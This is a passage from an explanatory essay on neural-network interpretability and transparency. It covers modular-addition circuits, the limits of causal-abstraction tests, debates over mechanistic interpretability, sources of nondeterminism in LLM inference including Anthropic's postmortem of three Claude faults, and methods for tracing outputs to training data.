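In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, a Clock and a Pizza, and concluded that both use the same algorithm. They grouped the middle units by the circle each responded to and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, the inputs to a group formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, with more than 99 per cent of the variance in two dimensions. They found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks, and write that the Clock "does not occur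 naturally in practice".

This does not entirely rule out the Clock. The disc describes the inputs to the middle units, and the two networks still differ in Zhong and colleagues' measurements of the output scores. Part of the disagreement is about how much two computations can differ and still count as the same algorithm.

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025), answers that question more generously. It treats the Clock and the Pizza as different ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, just as two different programs can both carry out merge sort. It likens that algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave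 a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

That theorem needs a modulus that can be split into factors, but 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar without factors. Each unit is active for answers on one stretch of its circle, and stretches on different circles overlap in few places, so a handful of circles is enough to pick out the answer. They checked this in networks with one to four layers and with various moduli. They do not know why some networks learn a handful of circles while others learn one for nearly every possible frequency, and they ask whether networks are learning something everyone has missed.

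Later researchers have also revised such accounts for other kinds of arithmetic. McCracken and colleagues recount how one group generalised the Clock to networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a list). Another group then found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions.

Sometimes a network looks unintelligible only because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of multiplication with remainders had found that networks seemed to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this impression came from a method of analysis suited to addition. Multiplication can be turned into addition by replacing each number with an exponent. With 7 as the modulus, the powers of 3 leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 for exponents 0 to 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and looks up exponent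 5, which gives 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When researchers organised the analysis by exponents, they found that the network used a few frequencies and that its algorithm was again addition on a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric identities in a very different kind of network, which adds numbers shown as images.

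### When several algorithms pass the test

With modular addition, researchers could at least look for measurements whose results would differ under the rival accounts. Sometimes the swap test itself cannot distinguish between rival accounts.

Suppose a network has three units that hold x, y and z, and an output unit that adds all three in one step. A researcher believes that the network adds x and y first. She treats the units for x and y as one part and replaces their values with x′ and y′ from another input. The output is x′ + y′ + z every time, as her algorithm predicts, so the algorithm scores 100 per cent. A colleague who believes that the network adds y and z first can group those two units instead and also score 100 per cent. Both are wrong about the order, because the network adds all three values at once.

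Smaller swaps would expose the mistake. If she swaps only the unit for x, the output changes to x′ + y + z, which would be impossible if the network had already merged x and y into a single number. She could also compare the part's activations for (1, 8) and (4, 5), which should be the same if the part holds only the sum.

The test becomes even easier to pass if researchers may match the algorithm to the network however they like. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows them to translate the activations with any one-to-one function before a swap and translate them back afterwards. Suppose a unit holds the total of the three numbers, which the network then outputs. Someone claims that the network instead computes two things, half the total (rounded down) and whether the total is odd. A total of 6 then becomes "3, even" and a total of 15 becomes "7, odd". Replacing the 6's "even" with the 15's "odd"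 gives "3, odd", which translates back to 7. The network outputs 7, as predicted, and the prediction will also hold for every other pair of totals.

The translation works out whether a number is odd, and no part of this network does. In general, if the activations identify the input, a flexible enough translation can read the input from them, carry out the proposed algorithm itself, and set the activations to whatever values lead to the predicted output. The score would then give very little information about the network.

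One reply is to allow only rotations, as in the example of the two units. This limit is reasonable because units in later layers work on weighted sums of the activations, so they can use information stored along a direction. The odd-or-even claim would then fail immediately. But the limit may exclude some correct accounts if a network stores an intermediate value in a form that no rotation separates.

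Researchers can also run the same matching procedure on an untrained network. If the procedure scores about as well there, the algorithm must have come from the procedure rather than the trained network. Hewitt and Liang use the same reasoning in their control for probes.

A third reply accepts that an explanation depends on how the algorithm is matched to the network. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) states that an algorithm can be a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment between the two. Two accounts that use different alignments may then both be correct, just as the same program can be correctly described in terms of lists or memory cells. This seems right for the Clock and the Pizza if they are two versions of one abstract algorithm. But it is too lenient towards the odd-or-even account, which describes steps that the network does not take.

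The score also depends on which swaps researchers choose. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. Researchers could therefore report a high score on a convenient selection. An assessor should ask which matchings the researchers tried, which swaps they left out, and whether the rival algorithms they considered would have scored lower.

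### How much work an explanation saves

One can also judge an explanation by whether it makes proving something about the network easier. One can prove that the modular addition network is always right by running it on all 12,769 pairs. A *compact proof* would use knowledge of how the network works to prove the same thing with much less computation.

A short proof shows that the ideal Clock algorithm is correct for every a and b. Because 113 is prime, each circle's score equals 1 only when c is the right answer and is lower for every other c, so the right answer always has the highest total.

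The real network follows the formula only approximately. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the five scores explains 95 per cent of the variance in the output. The other 5 per cent is small on average but could still be large enough on a few pairs to produce a wrong answer. A proof about the real network has to limit this remainder for every pair. If that requires running the network on every pair, the explanation has saved no work.

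Compactness helps against the odd-or-even account, which passes every swap but doesn't shorten the proof, because one must know the total before splitting it. The standard is demanding, and it has little practical value for a small network, because a computer can check all 12,769 pairs in moments. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word prompts, which is too many to check one by one. Only a proof that used some knowledge of the model's structure could cover them all.

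### Graphs for a single prompt

Researchers seldom have a complete algorithm to propose for a language model. They can look for one, a prompt at a time, by building an *attribution graph*. They first train substitutes for some of the model's layers. Each substitute has many units, but only a few are active at once, so that people can describe the units more easily, as with sparse autoencoders. Researchers then run a prompt and calculate how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the next word. The strongest contributions become the arrows of the graph.

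These arrows come closer to Creel's structural transparency than similarity scores do, because they represent influence. But they describe the substitute model. If the substitute predicts a different next word from the original model, the graph explains a prediction that the original did not make. Even if the predictions match, the two models may have computed them differently. Researchers therefore have to test the graph on the original model, by changing the activations it picks out and checking whether the output changes as the graph implies.

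A graph for one prompt also has the limitation that Creel found in tracing a single path through a program. The graph might show that the model named a capital city by first identifying the country, but not whether the model does so for other countries or wordings. To support a claim about the algorithm, someone has to state the general rule and test it with swaps between many prompts.

### Whether the approach can work for large networks

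In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook think that mechanistic interpretability can help us understand a whole system, which explanations of single decisions, such as LIME's, do not. They recommend studying a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into smaller tasks, finding the parts that perform them, and testing by experiment how those parts work together.

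The main example is a group of units in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that respond to curves. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how earlier layers detect edges, combine them into lines and slight curves, and then build curves from those. The units might instead have learned particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them with artificial curves and found that the response did not depend on colour or filling. One of the researchers then used the algorithm they had inferred to set the weights of a new network by hand, and it responded very much like the original. More than 50,000 parameters were involved, but a few sentences could describe what they did.

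Kästner and Crook also point to a practical benefit. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this mistake, but it made sense once researchers found units that respond both to a thing and to its written name.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that researchers should not expect to explain a complex network from its smallest parts, just as meteorologists do not predict the weather by following molecules. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could explain what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A short description will also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

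The commentary supports this with several disappointing results. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of units involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but these units did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Researchers who thought that a unit in BERT responded to one kind of sentence found that it responded to quite different ones in another dataset. DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. AI Frontiers concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and recommends studying patterns of activity across many units, which researchers can already use to change how models behave.

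The argument about compression is the strongest part of this, and the modular addition network partly supports it, since the network has about 226,000 weights and its algorithm fits into a few lines. But nobody needs that network, because one line of ordinary code does modular addition. People use large networks for tasks they have no such code for, such as holding a conversation, and it would be surprising if the algorithm for that were short.

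Kästner and Crook anticipate the objection about size and reply that patterns recur within a network, and that a useful description need not cover every parameter. This is a fair answer for parts of a network. An engineer can understand how an operating system saves a file, even though the whole system has no short description. The curve detectors are similar, as is the step Gurnee and colleagues later altered in Claude, from "spider" to the number of legs.

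It is a weaker answer to Kästner and Crook's claim that the approach can show how a system works as a whole, because their example covers one ability in the first five layers of one network. It also does not deal with unusual cases. A description that leaves out parameters may leave out the ones that matter for a strange input, and the researcher will not know until the network receives that input.

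A weakness of the critique is that it judges the field by whether it has made AI safer or more controllable. By that measure, changing a model's behaviour without knowing its algorithm counts as success. Functional or structural transparency is a different goal, and patterns of activity alone do not achieve it. The critique also lists failures but does not mention modular addition, where the research produced a detailed account that survived testing, although people still argue about what to call it.

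### Which standards a successful test would meet

A candidate algorithm that passes these tests gives functional transparency about the learned algorithm if it covers the network's whole task and the tests include unusual inputs. The modular addition network comes close to meeting this standard, and the remaining dispute is mostly about how detailed the statement of the algorithm has to be. For BERT, the candidate algorithm held only for some of the examples, and one relation at a time, so it falls well short.

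The tests contribute even more to structural transparency, if the weights count as the code. Nanda and colleagues can name the 44 units that serve the circle with k = 14, say what the output weights do with them, and predict the effect of removing that circle. They can say less about the 79 units that did not fit a formula well. A single successful swap shows only that one part carries a certain value and that the rest of the network uses it as the algorithm specifies.

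Decomposability also improves, at least for a reader who finds a cosine intuitive, but simulatability does not. The algorithm is short enough to carry out by hand, but Lipton asks whether a person can carry out the network's own calculations. The connections into and out of the middle units alone require 131,072 multiplications, which would take more than a week at five seconds each.

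## Checking what happened in a run and in training

Someone could know the modular addition network's algorithm completely without being able to explain why it gave a wrong answer in a particular run, or why training produced five circles instead of six. Explaining the wrong answer requires run transparency, which is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, while explaining the circles requires knowledge of training. Lipton's algorithmic transparency is also about training, but it concerns what the learning algorithm guarantees.

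### What a record of a run must contain

An assessor can test a run's record by using it to repeat the run. If the output differs, either the record omits something that affected the run or the original run had a fault that did not recur. For a language model, the record needs at least seven entries.

| Record | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Full input, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents | Corrupted or unexpected data |
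| Model version and server settings | A request that reached the wrong model or a wrongly configured server |
| Numerical precision | Rounding that changed the output |
| Random seed and temperature | An unlikely draw that looks like a fault |
| Batch size, and how the server divided the request | A different order of arithmetic |
| Compiled code, with the versions of libraries and drivers | An error that the source code does not contain |
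| Type and number of chips, with their memory-fault logs | Flipped bits and differences between chips |

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one), and the software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3. The software picks "yes" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.7, and "no" otherwise. The seed determines the random numbers, so an assessor who has it can recompute them and find out whether a strange word was an unlucky draw. The temperature controls how strongly the draw favours probable tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one.

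Precision is the number of digits the machine keeps. Near 10, neighbouring numbers are 0.0625 apart in BF16 and about 0.008 apart in FP16, though both are 16-bit formats. Two tokens with scores of 10.02 and 10.03 therefore tie in BF16, because both round to 10, but remain distinct in FP16. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) show that the same model and prompt on the same hardware can give different outputs in the two formats, even when the software always takes the most probable token. They tried recomputing the final scores in 32 bits whenever the leading tokens' scores were close. On one type of chip, this raised the rate of exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points when few requests ran together. The benefit disappeared when eight or more ran together, where rounding errors from earlier in the network dominated.

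Hardware and software versions have similar effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that outputs varied between them, though much less with 32-bit arithmetic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists driver versions and library updates as causes.

### Why the order of arithmetic matters

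The batch size is the least obvious entry, since it depends on what other people are asking. It affects the output because computers round after each addition. In ordinary floating-point numbers,

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The usual 64-bit floating-point format keeps about 16 significant digits, and near 10²⁰ the numbers it can represent are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ therefore gives 10²⁰ again, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0. If the machine does the subtraction first, the result is 0.1.

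A network adds thousands of products to compute each token's score, and rounding can make the result depend slightly on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and a token's score is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04. If the machine adds the contributions to 10.0 one at a time, each sum of 10.04 rounds back to 10.0, and the final score is 10.0. If it adds the contributions together first, they make 0.16, and the final score rounds to 10.2. If another token scores 10.1, the order of addition determines which token ranks higher.

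*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, uses the example with 10²⁰ to explain why language models give varying answers even at temperature zero. The company found that the variation does not come mainly from the chip's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order and having their results added as they arrive, although people often blame this. When it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last digit.

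The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on the number of requests. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a table, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose products reached a million. The server will give the same answers if it receives the same set of requests, but users can't control what others send.

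To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

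Both statements are true, so a check for errors would find nothing. To explain why one user got "New York City", an assessor would need to know how many requests the server was handling and how it had split up that user's request, but presumably not what the other users wrote.

Changing the software can make this part of the record unnecessary. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the rewritten operations instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

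### Three faults in Claude

The variation in the Feynman answers was harmless, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025, even though the model itself had not changed.

One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the system spread its load made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

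Another fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected two Opus models for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault came from the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler ran some operations in 32 bits, so different operations could give different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround, and in late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed it. The workaround had been hiding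 a different error. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results on these chips, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Reading the source code would not have exposed the compiler error, because the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. The error also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the error had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too.

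Investigators can use a run's records only if they are allowed to read them. Anthropic's privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported, which made it harder to find examples of the faults. Its routine evaluations also did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation.

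### What recorded activations would have added

If Anthropic had saved the activations from every affected run, they would have been most useful for locating the compiler error. The error occurred after the network had computed its probabilities, so the activations alone would have looked normal and pointed to the right token. An engineer who compared them with the token that actually appeared would have known to look at the selection step. However, saving the activations might have hidden the error, because the error was sensitive to the extra operations that saving requires.

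For the routing error, an engineer could have run the same request on a correctly configured server and compared the activations layer by layer. A difference might have shown where the computation went wrong, but not that the request had gone to the wrong server. One line in a log would have shown that. The nonsensical tokens are harder to judge, because Anthropic does not say where in the calculation the probabilities went wrong. Normal activations in the last layer would have shown that the fault occurred after that layer.

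In the Feynman experiment, the activations would have shown that the candidates for the 103rd token had almost equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference could decide between them. That is part of the explanation, but the activations would not have shown that the rounding difference came from the batch size.

Activations take up a lot of space. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer produces about 1.3 gigabytes for a 1,000-token answer, even if engineers save only each layer's output. If the server is deterministic, they can save the other records and recompute the activations when needed. But this gives the values the network should have had, which may differ from the ones it did have. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the original run, the repeated run will give a different output, so engineers can tell that something happened but not which bit flipped.

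### Knowing the steps of training without knowing the result

Duede and the philosopher Kevin Davey call the training of deep networks "algorithmically and structurally transparent" in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Well-maintained code for it is freely available, and students in introductory courses often write their own. Lipton wrote in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that modern deep learning lacks algorithmic transparency.

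The two claims are compatible. Duede and Davey use "algorithmically transparent" for what Creel calls functional transparency, meaning that people know the steps of the learning algorithm and how the training code carries them out. Lipton means that nobody can guarantee what those steps will produce.

A network with two weights, u and v, shows how both can be true. Its output is v · max(0, u · x), and we train it on one example, with input 1 and correct output 1. The error is (v · max(0, u) − 1)². Gradient descent with small steps ends at different weights depending on the starting weights.

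| Starting u and v | Final u and v | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 0.1 | 2.06 and 0.49 | 0 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

When u starts below zero, the middle unit outputs 0, and a small change to either weight doesn't affect the error. The slope is therefore zero, so training never changes either weight. Someone who knew every step of gradient descent might not have expected this.

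With so few weights, we can work out a guarantee. Training succeeds exactly when u and u + v both start above zero. So Lipton's demand is not impossible for neural networks in principle. But this guarantee covers only one training example. If the correct output were −1, u − v would have to start above zero instead of u + v. Lipton also wants assurance for datasets nobody has seen yet, as we have for linear models. And a large network has billions of weights and a far more complicated error surface.

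### Training-opacity

Søgaard defines a third standard, by which a network is *training-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data. This standard concerns the particular data as well as the procedure, whereas Duede and Davey's question concerns only the procedure. It also differs from Lipton's standard in requiring an explanation after training instead of a guarantee beforehand.

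He tests the same five properties against this definition as he did for inference-opacity. He considers size enough to make a model's predictions opaque, but not its training. A naive Bayes classifier for film reviews may have a million parameters, but each comes from a simple count, such as the share of negative reviews that contain the word "dull". Continuity, nonlinearity and instrumentality are not enough to make training opaque either.

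Incremental training is a source of training opacity, because the result of learning from small batches can depend on their order. The one-weight model that illustrated Lipton's criterion had two training examples, an input of 1 (correct output 2) and an input of 2 (correct output 3). If the weight w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, training on the first example and then the second gives w = 0.72, while the reverse order gives 0.74. Søgaard argues that even a network with two weights is training-opaque if each weight has been updated thousands of times in this way and nobody recorded the order.

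Søgaard makes an exception for algorithms that are guaranteed to converge. ID5R, for example, builds a decision tree one example at a time but always ends with the same tree, whatever order the examples come in. The one-weight model is similar, since both orders approach w = 1.6 over many passes if the steps shrink suitably. Søgaard's standard agrees with Lipton's here, because a proof that training has only one possible result makes its history irrelevant.

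Without such a proof, researchers need the network's history. Søgaard compares the task to explaining how someone came to be the person they are, which would take a complete record of their life. Training a network with a million weights on a million batches involves a trillion individual weight updates. A complete log of these would satisfy a requirement for records, but nobody could read it, so researchers look for summaries.

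### Tracing an output to its training data

*Training-data attribution* tries to identify the training examples that most influenced an output. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, notes that a model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default. The survey also criticizes leading companies for keeping their data secret, but publishing the data would not create these links.

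The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, train again and see what changes. Trained on both examples, the one-weight model ends at w = 1.6 and outputs 4.8 for an input of 3. Without the example whose input is 2, it ends at w = 2 and outputs 6, so that example lowered the output by 1.2.

Now suppose the training data contain that example twice. The model then answers 4.67 for an input of 3. Removing one copy changes the answer only to 4.80, but removing both changes it to 6. Removing one copy at a time therefore understates their combined effect. Web text contains many near-copies, so a low score for one document does not show that its content had no influence.

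Retraining a large language model once for every document would take far too much computation. Hohensinner and colleagues mention one dataset of up to 15 trillion tokens. Older approximations, called influence functions, avoid retraining but require calculating with the Hessian, a table that describes how the error curves for every pair of weights. For a billion weights, the full table would have 10¹⁸ entries.

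*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this calculation intractable at its scale. Instead, it takes the model's internal representation of an output and retrieves the pieces of training text with the most similar representations. The paper states that this does not estimate the effect of removing a piece. A passage can closely resemble an output without having influenced it, for example if the model had already learned the same fact from other texts.

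*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It adjusts the model in opposite directions, by gradient ascent and gradient descent, and compares the training losses of the two resulting models to find influential examples. The paper compares its results with models retrained from scratch and reports strong agreement. This is the right kind of check, but it is practical only for models that take little compute to retrain.

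Another approach is to design the model to make attribution easier. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) routes each prediction through a set of prototypes, which serve as traces of the training data. The method can attribute single tokens, but it cannot yet attribute passages to the training documents that influenced them.

Different training data attribution methods can point to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want. An assessor should ask which methods the researchers tried, and whether removing the examples they named changes the output more than removing random ones.

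Even a correct attribution may apply to only one training run. Søgaard points out that two networks with different random starting weights will respond to different examples, even if they see the same data in the same order, because what a network learns from an example depends on its state at that moment. Attribution can therefore reduce training-opacity for the network studied, but the results may not hold for the next network trained. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples that most influenced a model earlier in training are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

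### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

Researchers can also follow a network's representations through training by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Separate sparse autoencoders for each checkpoint would be hard to compare, since even two trained on the same activations learn different features. A *crosscoder* avoids this by using one set of latents for several checkpoints. For three checkpoints, it computes

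- f = max(0, A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + A₃x₃ + b)
- x̂₁ = B₁f + d₁, and likewise for x̂₂ and x̂₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the activations for the same text at the three checkpoints, and f is the shared list of latent values. Each checkpoint has its own matrices A and B, so a latent can have a large effect on the reconstruction at one checkpoint and almost none at another.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layers of three language models, each with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints between which the models' grammar had changed. Pythia-1B's accuracy at choosing between singular and plural verbs, for example, rose from chance to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. For each latent, they estimated how much switching it off would weaken the model's preference for the correct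 verb at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the total for the three checkpoints. Effects of 0.1, 3.4 and 1.5, for instance, would give shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30.

| Description of the latent | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
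| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models begin with features for particular tokens and gradually build more general ones. The latents for "-ists" and for plural nouns fit this account, but the one for "man" fits less well, since it matters early, hardly at all in the middle, and again at the end. The shares also show only how an effect was divided among the checkpoints, not how large it was. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around one point in training, with more complex ones appearing later.

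It can be hard to tell when a model learned something. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the readout, the table of weights that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. A token's score is h · w, where h is the activations and w is that token's row in the table. Training changes both, so the score can change because the model represents the input differently or because the readout uses that representation differently.

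One study compared 32 checkpoints of each of several models. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly by training step 512, when the model's choice of verb was still no better than chance. A test of the model's outputs would therefore have dated this knowledge later than the probe did. Without an intervention, however, the probe does not show that the model was already using the information.

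Applying a later readout to earlier activations gave less clear results. For Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the final readout raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 per cent. When He and colleagues first rotated the final readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent. The improvement therefore depended on how the readout was oriented relative to the activations, so it does not show that the early model had the knowledge and lacked only a better readout.

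He and colleagues also changed the training itself, training small models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, and varying only how fast the readout learned. The readout's features typically peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 at the normal rate, and step 32 at four times the normal rate. The fastest readout lowered the error considerably early on, but the final errors were almost the same.

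This experiment comes closer to Lipton's demand than the others because it relates a choice in the learning algorithm to what happens in training, but it still falls far short. He et al. ran each setting only once, and the readout made up about 42 per cent of these small models' parameters, compared with 10 per cent in Pythia-1B. They also found that the readout reorganised between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training in three sizes of Pythia. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training recipe, they found a similar period at 1 to 3 per cent but could not distinguish it from chance.

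If such patterns held across many models, engineers could use them to forecast how training would go and notice when a run departed from the usual course. But a forecast can fail on new data, and Lipton asks for a proof that it won't fail. We can say before training which starting points will succeed for the network with two weights. The checkpoint studies describe what happened to Pythia at particular steps, but they don't establish what would have happened with other data or other starting weights.
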